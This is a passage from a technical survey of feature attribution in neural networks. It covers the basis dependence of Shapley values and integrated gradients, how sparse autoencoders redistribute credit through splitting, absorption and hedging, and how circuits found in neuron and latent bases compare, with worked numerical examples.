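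A different axiom favours the Shapley value. *Ordinal Cost Sharing* (Sprumont, 1996) proposes that cost shares shouldn't depend on the scales used to measure the goods, even if a change of scale is nonlinear. According to its published abstract, the Shapley–Shubik rule, which is the Shapley value with a zero baseline, satisfies this axiom, but the Aumann–Shapley method does not. For example, recoding x as x² can change the Aumann–Shapley shares.

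Sundararajan and Najmi brought these results into machine learning. Their *affine scale invariance* extends the rescaling axiom to shifts of the zero point, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. They argue that the Shapley value with a fixed baseline is the only method with one set of properties, and that IG is the only method with another. Both sets contain linearity, symmetry, affine scale invariance and zero credit for unused features. The Shapley value's set adds demand monotonicity, which means that if the output never falls as a feature's value rises, the feature's credit doesn't fall either. IG's set adds proportionality, which means that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's credit is proportional to its value.

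The argument that IG is unique relies on cost-sharing theorems, which assume that producing more never lowers the cost, but a neural network's output can rise or fall as a feature increases. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives a counterexample to the uniqueness claim. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restore uniqueness by adding a version of positivity, which requires that no feature get negative credit if the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. Only IG satisfies this condition together with linearity, the sum rule, affine scale invariance and proportionality.

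IG is undefined if the diagonal runs along a kink in the model. For example, the slopes of max(x, y) at (1, 1) don't exist anywhere on the diagonal. Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, solves this by averaging over small random departures from the diagonal, which gives each feature 1/2 here. Haimanko proves that this is the only method that satisfies essentially the same five axioms on two classes of cost functions, one of which consists of piecewise linear functions that never decrease.

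### What stays the same in every linear basis

The total stays the same in every basis, because it depends only on the model's output at the input and at the baseline.

An intervention's effect also stays the same if the analyst specifies the whole change to the activation. For example, "subtract (2, 0)" describes the same experiment in every basis once the analyst converts the vector. The change made by "ablate the first feature" depends on the basis, as the three ablations of (1, 0) showed.

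The analyst still has to run the intervention on the model. Guo and colleagues prove that recorded activations and outputs may be consistent with any result. Suppose the second neuron's activation, h₂, is zero in all the recordings. The models f and f + 5h₂ then agree on all of them, but adding one unit to h₂ has an effect that is 5 larger in the second model. Replacing 5 with other numbers can produce any effect. This problem is unavoidable with few recordings, because n activations vary along at most n − 1 independent directions. If the layer has more neurons than that, some directions remain untested.

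The sensitivity along a fixed direction v, ∇f · v, doesn't depend on the basis either. In a linear model, zero sensitivity means zero credit in every basis that contains v. But zero credit doesn't imply zero sensitivity, since the direction (1, 0) in the model 2h₁ + h₂ had a sensitivity of 2 and could still get zero credit. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses this sensitivity to test whether a linear readout of a model's activations relies on a concept with direction v. If the activations vary along v, all the attribution measures it considers are zero exactly when the sensitivity is zero. Researchers can therefore use any of them to check whether the readout is completely independent of the concept, even though their nonzero values may differ.

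IG also gives a stable score to a whole subspace if the analyst fixes what lies outside it. Suppose a subspace V and a complement W together span the activation space. The change from baseline to input then splits in exactly one way into a part v in V and a part w in W. Adding up the IG credits of any basis of V gives

Σ (ḡ · bᵢ)(aᵢ − a′ᵢ) = ḡ · v

and the choice of basis inside V or W has no effect. In the xyz example, let V be the plane of x and y and let W be the z axis. The plane gets 2/3 whether the analyst uses x and y or p and q. The Shapley credits for the same plane add up to 2/3 in one basis and 1/2 in the other.

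Fixing V alone doesn't guarantee that its score stays the same. In this example, the average gradient is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the plane's credit changes with the direction chosen for W.

| Direction of W | Part of (1, 1, 1) in the plane | IG credit of the plane | IG credit of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
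| (−1, 0, 1) | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Always choosing the complement perpendicular to V gives a single complement for each network. But rewriting a network can change the angles between activations, as Cain found, so the perpendicular complement in the rewritten network may correspond to a different complement in the original.

### Invariance and correctness

A score can be the same under every recoding and still mislead an analyst about the model. With only one feature, the sum rule assigns it the whole change in output, so every method that obeys the rule gives the same score, however the feature is recoded. The following models take an input of 1 and have a baseline of 0.

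| Model | Credit | Slope near the input |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| 3x up to x = ½, then 2 − x | 1 | −1 |
| min(2x, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| max(1 − 2x, 2x − 1) | 0 | 2 |

The feature gets the same credit in three of the models, but a small increase in x raises the first one's output, lowers the second's and doesn't change the third's. In the last model, the feature gets no credit even though the output is more sensitive to it than in any of the others.

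Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalise this observation in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers methods that obey the sum rule and a linearity condition, including IG and the usual Shapley methods. The linearity condition means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the credit it would get in its own function. They prove that for any behaviour near the input and any credit, some model has both. The proof fixes the model's behaviour near the input and adjusts the model further away, where the baseline is, to produce the chosen credit.

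Suppose an analyst uses the credit to decide which of two behaviours a model has near the input. The worst-case rates of correct answers for the two behaviours can't add up to more than 1, a total the analyst could match by tossing a coin. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of the input and that the class of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions. Moderately sized neural networks meet the second condition, but purely linear models don't.

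The worst case could be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For the models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, they showed that under certain baselines the credit at x = 1 differs in sign from the slope 25% to 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of several tabular and image datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores had predicted the effect. IG and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods, did about as well as random guessing. Simple gradients and two other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

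These tests concern small changes near the input, whereas IG and Shapley scores divide up the difference in output between the input and a baseline that may be far away. The tests show that analysts shouldn't use the scores to predict the effect of a small change, but not that the scores divide that difference wrongly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the plain gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature. For larger changes, they recommend running the model many times on inputs with the changes of interest.

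Giving up the sum rule and linearity avoids the theorem but doesn't guarantee better predictions. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) gives up both and learns scores that determine which parts of a language model to keep when only a limited number can be kept. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so only the differences between scores matter. If the list contains just one part, its score stays at its starting value of zero whatever the part does. The scores therefore depend on the feature list even more directly than Shapley values do.

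### What to report

Sarpong and Commey end their July 2026 survey by proposing a checklist of ten items that attribution studies should report. The second item is what counts as a feature and how the researchers grouped features. Sarpong and Commey warn that scores for pixels, words and larger groups aren't directly comparable unless researchers state how they formed the groups. The other items cover the exact output under study, the baseline, the value function, the path or the method of sampling coalitions, the axioms that the method satisfies, approximation error, checks on the scores, and known ways in which the method can fail.

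The survey excludes mechanistic interpretability, so its checklist doesn't cover how to describe a basis of internal directions. The invariances suggest what to add. A study that reports Shapley values needs to include the complete list of features and their grouping, but not each feature's scale. A study that uses IG needs to report whether it recoded any feature nonlinearly. If it reports the credit of a direction or subspace inside a network, it should also specify the complement, but it doesn't need to specify a basis within the complement.

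## How do sparse autoencoders redistribute credit?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features during training, and the analyst doesn't choose them directly. Standard training doesn't account for how an activation affects the model's output, so two SAEs can reach similar losses but divide credit among their features very differently.

The credits in a linear model must still add up to the same total, so any credit one latent loses goes to other latents, the decoder bias or the reconstruction error. The examples below set the bias to zero.

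### Splitting

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic described *splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks.

Suppose a broad latent gets a credit of 10 on every punctuation mark, and an unrelated latent gets 3. A larger SAE replaces the broad latent with five narrow ones, each active on a different fifth of the marks. The narrow latent active on a given mark still gets 10, but each narrow latent averages only 2 across all the marks, so the unrelated latent now ranks first by average credit.

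The way an analyst summarises credit over a dataset affects which latents count as important. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) score each latent by a high percentile, such as the 99th, of the absolute value of its gradient times activation. They then keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the summed scores.

| Summary of credit | Broad latent | Each narrow latent | Unrelated latent | Kept before the split | Kept after the split |
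|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 2 | 3 | both | all six |
| 99th percentile | 10 | 10 | 3 | both | only the five narrow ones |

With percentiles, the narrow latents keep their high scores, but the summed scores rise from 13 to 53. The five narrow latents account for 50 of the 53, so the 90% rule drops the unrelated latent, although its credit hasn't changed. Percentiles also fail if latents are split finely enough, because a latent active on fewer than 1% of tokens has a 99th percentile of zero.

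Martin-Linares and Ling used this rule to look for latents that stay useful when an SAE is retrained. They trained seven SAEs in turn on Google's Gemma-2-2B, each time carrying over only the selected latents' encoder directions. The rule selected 197 latents in both of the last two rounds. When they started from random directions instead, the SAEs soon stopped using them, so the selected directions were useful for reconstruction. This doesn't show how much the selected directions affect the model's output, and the researchers note that ablation would measure importance more directly.

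A latent can split for reasons other than the model itself making finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues that shows this, using data from two clusters of random points in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two latents. In GPT-2 Small, the same researchers found a simple two-way distinction about word position spread over at least ten latents, most of them active on separate sets of prompts with no obvious theme.

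### Splitting a direction between latents that are active together

Splitting can also reduce credit on a single token if the parts are active together. Liu and Deng (2026) show this in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* for scores they calculate from a model's weights, without running any text through it. They pass each latent's decoder direction through the next attention layer's weights to see which other latents it would attend to.

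Suppose a latent has direction x and scores s with another latent. A larger dictionary might represent x as the sum of two latents with directions αx and (1 − α)x. If we ignore normalisation, the score is linear in the direction, so the two latents score αs and (1 − α)s. Ordinary credit divides in the same proportions when both are active.

A moderate drop in a latent's score can greatly reduce its share of attention, because attention depends on the exponentials of the scores. For example, if one of 32,768 latents scores 15 and the rest score 0, it gets 99% of the attention. If its score falls to 7.5, it gets 5%.

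Liu and Deng call a latent a query specialist if, in at least one attention head, it would give more than 95% of its attention to ten latents. About 54% of latents passed this test in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 10% in Llama-3.1-8B, whose SAEs had twice as many latents. They suggest splitting as one reason for the difference, but didn't test it. Having more latents also makes the test harder to pass, because attention is divided among more of them.

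Their derivation omits the rescaling of each direction to a standard length before the scores are computed. This rescaling removes the factor α if both parts point exactly along x, but the scores can still fall if the parts point in different directions. If x is the sum of two perpendicular parts of equal length, and only the component along x affects the score, each part scores 71% of s. In the example above, that would reduce the attention from 99% to 55%.

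### Absorption

*Absorption* happens when a specific latent takes over a general latent's contribution on the inputs where both concepts apply. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily", which had its own latent.

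Shi and colleagues reproduce a derivation that shows why training can favour this. Suppose a general concept has the direction w₁ and a specific concept has the direction w₂, perpendicular to w₁ and of the same length, 1. The specific concept occurs only together with the general one, and the activation is then w₁ + w₂. An SAE can move a fraction δ of w₁ into the specific latent's direction, making it w₂ + δw₁, and lower the general latent's activation to 1 − δ on those inputs. The reconstruction remains exact:

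(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂

If the model's sensitivities to w₁ and w₂ are 2 and 1, an input with both concepts gives the credits below. The last column is the L1 sparsity penalty when both latents' directions are scaled to length 1.

| δ | Credit to the general latent | Credit to the specific latent | Total | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| ½ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.62 |
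| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |

The last row has the lowest penalty, but its reconstruction is no better. As in the earlier changes of basis, replacing the other direction changes the general latent's coefficient, here from 1 to 0. Ablating the general latent on these inputs therefore has no effect, but steering along its direction still does.

The general latent still gets a credit of 2 on inputs with only the general concept. If the specific concept appears in a fifth of the general concept's inputs, the general latent's average credit falls only from 2 to 1.6. An analyst who looks at averages, or at the inputs that activate the latent most strongly, could easily miss that the latent gets no credit when the specific concept is present.

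The derivation covers one family of SAEs and doesn't prove that training always ends in absorption. The best-known case in a language model comes from *A is for Absorption*, a 2024 paper on spelling in Gemma-2-2B that Shi and colleagues review. One latent was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which activated a latent specific to that word. Ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits (the model's raw scores for possible next tokens). No other latent had an effect as large as 0.5 logits. The effect disappeared after the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent, which shows that this direction was responsible.

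In the same work, average absorption rates across many SAEs reached about 0.35 and were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. These rates cover only first-letter spelling and depend on three thresholds that the researchers set by hand.

A sparsity penalty can also combine concepts that don't imply each other. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a single latent for "red triangle". If separate latents for "red" and "triangle" would have received attributions of 2 and 1, the combined latent gets 3, and an analyst can't tell how much of that is due to the colour.

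### Hedging

Using a smaller dictionary reduces splitting and absorption but causes *hedging*, in which the SAE merges parts of correlated features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this happens when an SAE has fewer latents than there are underlying features. The reconstruction error causes hedging, rather than the sparsity penalty, and it gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower.

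An SAE with one latent is enough to show the effect on credit. Suppose two equally common features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and sometimes occur together. The single direction that minimizes average squared error is (1, 1), halfway between them. The credits for the model 2h₁ + h₂ are as follows.

| Features present | Credit to the latent | Credit to the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
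| Second only | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 0 | 3 |

When only one of the two features is present, the latent reconstructs the activation as half of each feature. The latent therefore gets the same credit in the first two rows, even though one feature contributes twice as much to the output as the other. The reconstruction error accounts for the difference between the latent's credit and the feature's actual contribution.

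Chanin and colleagues believe that SAEs for language models almost always meet both conditions for hedging. They also suspect that hedging helps explain why SAEs do worse than methods trained on labelled examples. But Shi and colleagues point out that neural networks can themselves merge correlated features, so an SAE latent that merges them may be describing the network correctly.

### Credit that no latent receives

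Even when an SAE finds the right directions, some credit can end up in the reconstruction error, for example because an L1 penalty shrinks the activations. If the loss is the squared error plus the sum of the activations, the best code for h = (3, 2) in the standard basis is (2.5, 1.5). For the model 2h₁ + h₂, the two latents then get 5 and 1.5 instead of 6 and 2, and the remaining 1.5 goes to the reconstruction error.

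In this example, the error makes up 4% of the activation's squared length but gets 19% of the credit. For the model h₁ − h₂, the same error would get no credit. Researchers usually report how much of the variation in activations an SAE explains, but this figure doesn't determine how much of the output its latents account for.

Larger SAEs leave smaller errors, but the improvement slows down. Shi and colleagues cite a curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. On this curve, the unexplained share of the variation falls from about 31% with 16,384 latents to 22% with a million, and levels off at 19%, though the 19% is an extrapolation beyond the SAEs they measured. Larger and smaller SAEs also tend to reconstruct the same tokens poorly.

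SAEs can also use many latents for directions that barely affect the model's output. At one point in a network, Braun and colleagues found that the direction with the most variation had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for that direction, while one they trained to preserve the model's output used two.

Attribution graphs have error terms too. With the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues tested on an 18-layer model, 39% of the influence from input to output, weighted by path strength, passed through at least one error term. The figure was 63% for single-layer transcoders of the same total size. Part of the difference may arise because the first transcoder gives shorter paths, which have fewer chances to pass through an error term.

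### Dictionary width and Matryoshka SAEs

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compare more than 200 SAEs of seven types, most with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. One test measures how many latents it takes to remove a concept. They train a linear classifier to recognise professions from a model's activations, using data in which profession and gender are correlated, so the classifier also learns to rely on gender. They then ablate the latents most relevant to gender, usually 20, and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions.

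Because the classifier is linear and takes the SAE's output as input, ablating 20 latents changes its score by exactly the sum of their credits. The test therefore measures how concentrated the credit for gender is. If 20 latents account for all the credit in a small SAE, and each splits into three in a larger SAE, ablating 20 of those 60 removes only about a third of the credit.

For most types of SAE, scores on this test fell as the dictionary grew. Ablating 20 latents removes a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary, but Karvonen and colleagues still found the decline when they ablated other numbers of latents, from 5 to 500. They suggest that splitting causes it. Alternatively, the larger SAEs may have needed more training, since SAEs of every size were trained on the same amount of text. Larger dictionaries did better on other measures, including reconstruction and how well a language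 model could describe individual latents.

Only the *Matryoshka SAE* generally improved on the gender test as it grew. Bussmann and colleagues designed it to keep general latents intact. Its latents form nested groups, in this case the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Each group must reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it, and the training loss adds up the groups' errors.

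In the absorption example, suppose the first group contains only the general latent. On an input with both concepts, that group reconstructs (1 − δ)w₁, with a squared error of 1 + δ². Full absorption (δ = 1) therefore doubles the group's error from 1 to 2, whereas an ordinary SAE is not penalized for absorption.

Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the average number of active latents in the same way but have no nested groups. The following results are for Gemma-2-2B with about 40 active latents per token.

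| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka design took about 50% longer to train and left slightly more of the activation in the error. (The absorption rates come from a revised measure, so they aren't comparable with the earlier figure of 0.35.)

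The first group of latents in a Matryoshka SAE is a narrow SAE, so it is prone to hedging. If half of the general concept's inputs also contain the specific one, the direction with the lowest squared error for a single latent with no biases is w₁ + 0.62w₂ rather than w₁. Some of the specific concept's credit would then go to the general latent, which is the reverse of absorption. Chanin and colleagues use their analysis of hedging to propose a modified Matryoshka SAE.

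The evidence for the Matryoshka design also calls for caution. Its advantage on the gender test didn't appear in Pythia-160M, a smaller model. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 audit of SAEBench that questions the test itself, since the same classifiers are used to select the latents and to measure the effect of removing them. On synthetic data with known features, the audit found that a dictionary with exactly the right coefficients ranked below 11 of 35 trained ones. Shi and colleagues add that nested groups impose a hierarchy from the start, so a hierarchy in the latents is not evidence of one in the model.

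### Do scores for latents predict interventions?

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether attribution scores for SAE latents match the effects of changing those latents. The study used GPT-2 Small, an SAE with 32,768 latents at the model's seventh layer, and SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

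They trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict the label from the latents at a sentence's last token. They scored the latents with SHAP, integrated gradients (IG) and gradient times input. The baseline was each latent's average over 100 training sentences. Most latents are zero on any given sentence, so a zero baseline would give them no credit.

The scores thus explain the classifiers, but Xie and Al-Moubayed measured the effects of the interventions on GPT-2 itself. They ablated latents or steered with them and recorded the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

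The main test covered 116 latents that had a nonzero weight in the linear classifier and were active in at least 5% of sentences. Splitting can change which latents pass this filter. If a latent active in 20% of sentences split evenly into five, each new latent would be active in 4% and be excluded.

For the linear classifier, the three attribution methods gave identical scores, as they must. For the neural network, the correlations between their rankings were 0.80 for IG and gradient times input, 0.62 for IG and SHAP, and 0.42 for SHAP and gradient times input. The next table shows how well each method's average scores over 2,000 sentences matched the effects of steering at the last token. "Size" ignores signs, and "direction" includes them. An asterisk marks correlations that were still statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

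| Score | Size, linear | Direction, linear | Size, neural network | Direction, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.26* | −0.05 | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| IG | 0.26* | −0.05 | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.26* | −0.05 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Classifier's weights | 0.10 | 0.41* | −0.01 | no sign |

The attribution methods' scores agreed with one another much more closely than with the intervention results. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods isn't evidence that their scores reflect causal effects. They are right, because methods that explain the same classifier from the same baseline can produce similar scores even if those scores carry no information about GPT-2.

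The failure to predict direction is less informative, at least for the linear classifier. A latent's average score there is

wⱼ · (its mean over the 2,000 sentences − its mean over the 100 baseline sentences)

where wⱼ is its weight in the classifier. Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same dataset, so the two means should be nearly equal. The sign of the difference depends mostly on which sentences the researchers happened to draw. The classifier's weights don't have this problem, and they predicted the direction of steering best, as one would expect of a measure of sensitivity.

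Scores for individual sentences avoid the averaging. In a test on 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed compared each sentence's SHAP scores with the effects of ablation, counting only latents active in that sentence. The correlation for direction was 0.14 with the linear classifier and 0.09 with the neural network. The averaged scores did worse, at −0.31 and −0.44. But for size, the averaged scores did better with the neural network, at 0.37 compared with 0.08.

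The scores also used a latent's average activation as the baseline, while the ablations used zero. Suppose a latent has a weight of 2, an activation of 0.5 and an average activation of 1. Its score is 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1, but setting it to zero lowers the classifier's output by 1, a credit of +1. The score and the ablation can therefore disagree about the sign of a latent's effect even if the classifier describes GPT-2 perfectly.

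In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed changed the sentences themselves, either adding a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence or deleting the only emotional word from a sentence. They checked whether the scores could pick out the latents whose activations had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions. The researchers infer that attribution detects the presence of a feature's influence better than its absence. But position could explain part of the difference, because the added clause always came at the end of the sentence, next to the token where they read the latents, while the deleted word could be anywhere.

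The study covers one task and one layer of a small model from 2019. The results also varied with the choice of latents. When the researchers repeated the steering test on ten random sets of 20 latents, none of the 150 correlations remained significant after correction.

Scores that explain the language model itself, such as the gradients that Guo and colleagues checked against ablations, have done better. Liu and Deng used the model's weights to find latents whose directions point towards a group of related output tokens, such as "trust" and "distrust". Ablating one of these latents changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. The median change was at most 0.13 for comparison latents whose directions had nearly the same length.

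That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Liu and Deng tested each pair on the prompt that activated the selected latent most strongly, without matching the two latents' activations. Ablation removes a latent's activation times its direction, so the selected latent may have had a larger effect partly because it was more active.

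## Do circuits found in different bases agree?

Scores for single units don't show how the units work together, so researchers use the scores to look for a *circuit*, a small part of a network that accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are". The units can be neurons, SAE latents, attention heads or whole blocks of a layer. Two circuits for the same behaviour can look very different if they are made of different kinds of units.

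### From scores to a circuit

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) extract circuits for subject-verb agreement. They use pairs of prompts that differ only in grammatical number, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measure how strongly the model prefers one verb form to the other. A unit's score estimates how much this preference would change if the unit took its value from the other prompt. They compute this estimate using integrated gradients (IG) with ten steps and average it over many pairs.

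They keep the units whose scores are above a threshold in absolute size. To test this circuit, they set every other unit to its average value over the dataset, which is called *mean ablation*. If m(C) is the model's preference with only circuit C intact, m(M) is the preference of the full model and m(∅) is the preference with every unit ablated, then

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

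*Completeness* is the same fraction measured with the circuit ablated and the rest of the model intact. (The sum rule is also called completeness, but the two are unrelated.) An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

In a linear model, a circuit's faithfulness is its share of the total credit, and its completeness is 1 minus that share. The table gives both values for the earlier model 2h₁ + h₂ at (3, 2), with ablated units set to zero. Each circuit contains only the unit with the most credit.

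| Feature directions | Unit kept | Activation that remains | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) and (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 1.25 | −0.25 |

A dictionary with a direction along (3, 2) would give a one-unit circuit with faithfulness exactly 1. The number of units in a faithful circuit therefore depends on the basis as well as the model.

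In a nonlinear model, a circuit can score well on faithfulness but poorly on completeness. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), a circuit that contains only x₁ has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness (where lower is better) is also 1, because x₂ alone produces the same output.

### Neurons and latents

Marks and colleagues compared circuits of SAE latents with circuits of neurons in two models.

| Model | Latents that explain most of the behaviour | Neurons needed to explain half |
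|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 500 | about 50,000 |

The comparison favours the latents in one respect, because their circuits could also include reconstruction errors, and each error counts as one unit although it is a whole vector. Marks and colleagues pointed this out and repeated the test without the errors. Removing the errors in the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, severely disrupted the model, while removing the others did less damage. Marks and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because early units respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones.

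The result also depends on what counts as a neuron. Each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which computes hidden activations with a nonlinear step and then maps them linearly to a shorter list of outputs. Marks and colleagues call any single coordinate of an activation a "neuron", even if no nonlinearity comes before it. They built their neuron circuits from coordinates of the outputs rather than from the hidden activations.

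Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared circuits of hidden activations with circuits of MLP outputs in Llama 3.1 8B. They used the same four types of sentence, with 300 pairs to find each circuit and 40 to test it. Using IG for both, they found that the circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller.

This is almost purely an effect of the basis, because the two lists describe the same contribution to the model. The output of the MLP is a weighted sum of fixed directions,

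output = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …

where hᵢ is the activation of hidden neuron i and wᵢ is the direction it writes to. The hidden neurons therefore act like the latents of a dictionary with more directions than dimensions. If g is the slope of the model's preference with respect to the MLP output, neuron i gets a credit of hᵢ(g · wᵢ), and the layer's total credit is the same in both lists.

Credit can still be much more concentrated in one basis than in another. Suppose one active hidden neuron adds the same amount to each of 100 output coordinates, and the model is equally sensitive to all of them. The neuron gets all the credit in the hidden-neuron basis, but each coordinate gets only 1% in the output basis, so a circuit there needs 90 coordinates to reach a faithfulness of 0.9. Arora and colleagues suggest that real networks concentrate credit in the hidden neurons because the nonlinearity acts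 on each of them separately.

With IG, circuits of hidden neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of latents. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by changing the attribution method to *RelP*, short for relevance patching. RelP runs the model as usual but alters the backward pass that computes the slopes, in three ways:

- It treats attention patterns and normalisation factors as constants.
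- For the activation function, it uses the output divided by the input instead of the slope at that point. Because the function is zero at zero, this ratio is the average slope between zero and the input, which IG would need many steps to estimate.
- Where the network multiplies two numbers, it halves the slope for each. In the earlier example of x₁x₂ at (1, 1), this gives each factor ½ instead of 1.

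Arora and colleagues show that RelP scores obey the sum rule with a single backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients (IG) needs ten. With RelP, about 200 hidden neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

RelP also improved circuits of MLP outputs, but it helped SAEs trained on those outputs only slightly and SAEs trained on the residual stream not at all. On a separate benchmark, where the units are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, RelP and a method that uses plain gradients both had an average error of 0.08, and an IG method had an average error of 0.10. The attribution method can therefore change which of two bases ranks higher, and two methods can also rank differently when the basis changes.

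The neuron circuits that Marks and colleagues found really were much larger than their latent circuits, but most of the difference probably came from using output coordinates. Arora and colleagues report that experiments on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B also support their conclusion, so it isn't specific to Llama. They also let the SAE circuits include reconstruction errors, which makes it more impressive that the neurons matched them.

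A small circuit can still be hard to understand. Crowdworkers in Marks and colleagues' study rated latents from Pythia-70M significantly more interpretable than neurons, although the neurons were again not specifically hidden neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

### Circuits across examples and tasks

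A circuit built from average scores may not describe what happens on any one example. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on six tasks, including two-digit addition and multiple-choice science questions, using five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of units with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the units kept for at least half of the examples.

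They then measured two properties. *Consistency* is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. *Specificity* is how much more accuracy a task loses when the researchers ablate its own circuit than when they ablate the circuits of the other five tasks. The results below use a version of IG.

| Units | Consistency (median) | Specificity (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
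| Hidden MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits of heads and blocks shared most of their units across tasks, and ablating another task's circuit damaged a task about as much as ablating its own. Neuron circuits mostly differed between tasks, but they also differed between examples of the same task. The pattern was similar with RelP.

The size of the units explains part of this. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks, each with 9,216 hidden neurons, and a block is likely to get a high score if any of its neurons matter. One example circuit could include at most 24 units, and in the two Gemma models more than 90% of the units in the task circuits were MLP blocks, so the circuits for any two tasks in those models had to share most of their units.

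Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B, and the results resembled those for neurons. Consistency was 17.3% for latents and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from the addition task. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for latents and 29.7% for neurons. Larger SAEs did not make the circuits more consistent on the three tasks where they were tested.

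The latent circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, averaging 226 units compared with 2,242. This doesn't show that latents are ten times as efficient, because most of the difference in size was present before the researchers looked for units that the examples had in common. On each example, they kept 10% of the latents that received a score, or roughly 1,100 to 3,100, but 10% of all the neurons, or about 24,000.

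A task circuit can leave out latents that matter for individual examples. In one task, the model has to continue a sentence such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with "Frodo". Ablating the 256 latents in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top 10% of latents made the correct name more than 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name vary between examples.

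Circuits made of the same kind of unit can also disagree when different attribution methods find them. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units they share divided by the number of units in either. For the same task, the IG and RelP circuits overlapped by 0.16 for neurons and 0.23 for heads and blocks. The IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, by 0.56 for heads and blocks.

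### How to compute an attribution graph

The circuits discussed so far are mainly lists of units. An attribution graph also shows how the units affect one another on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build one in several steps.

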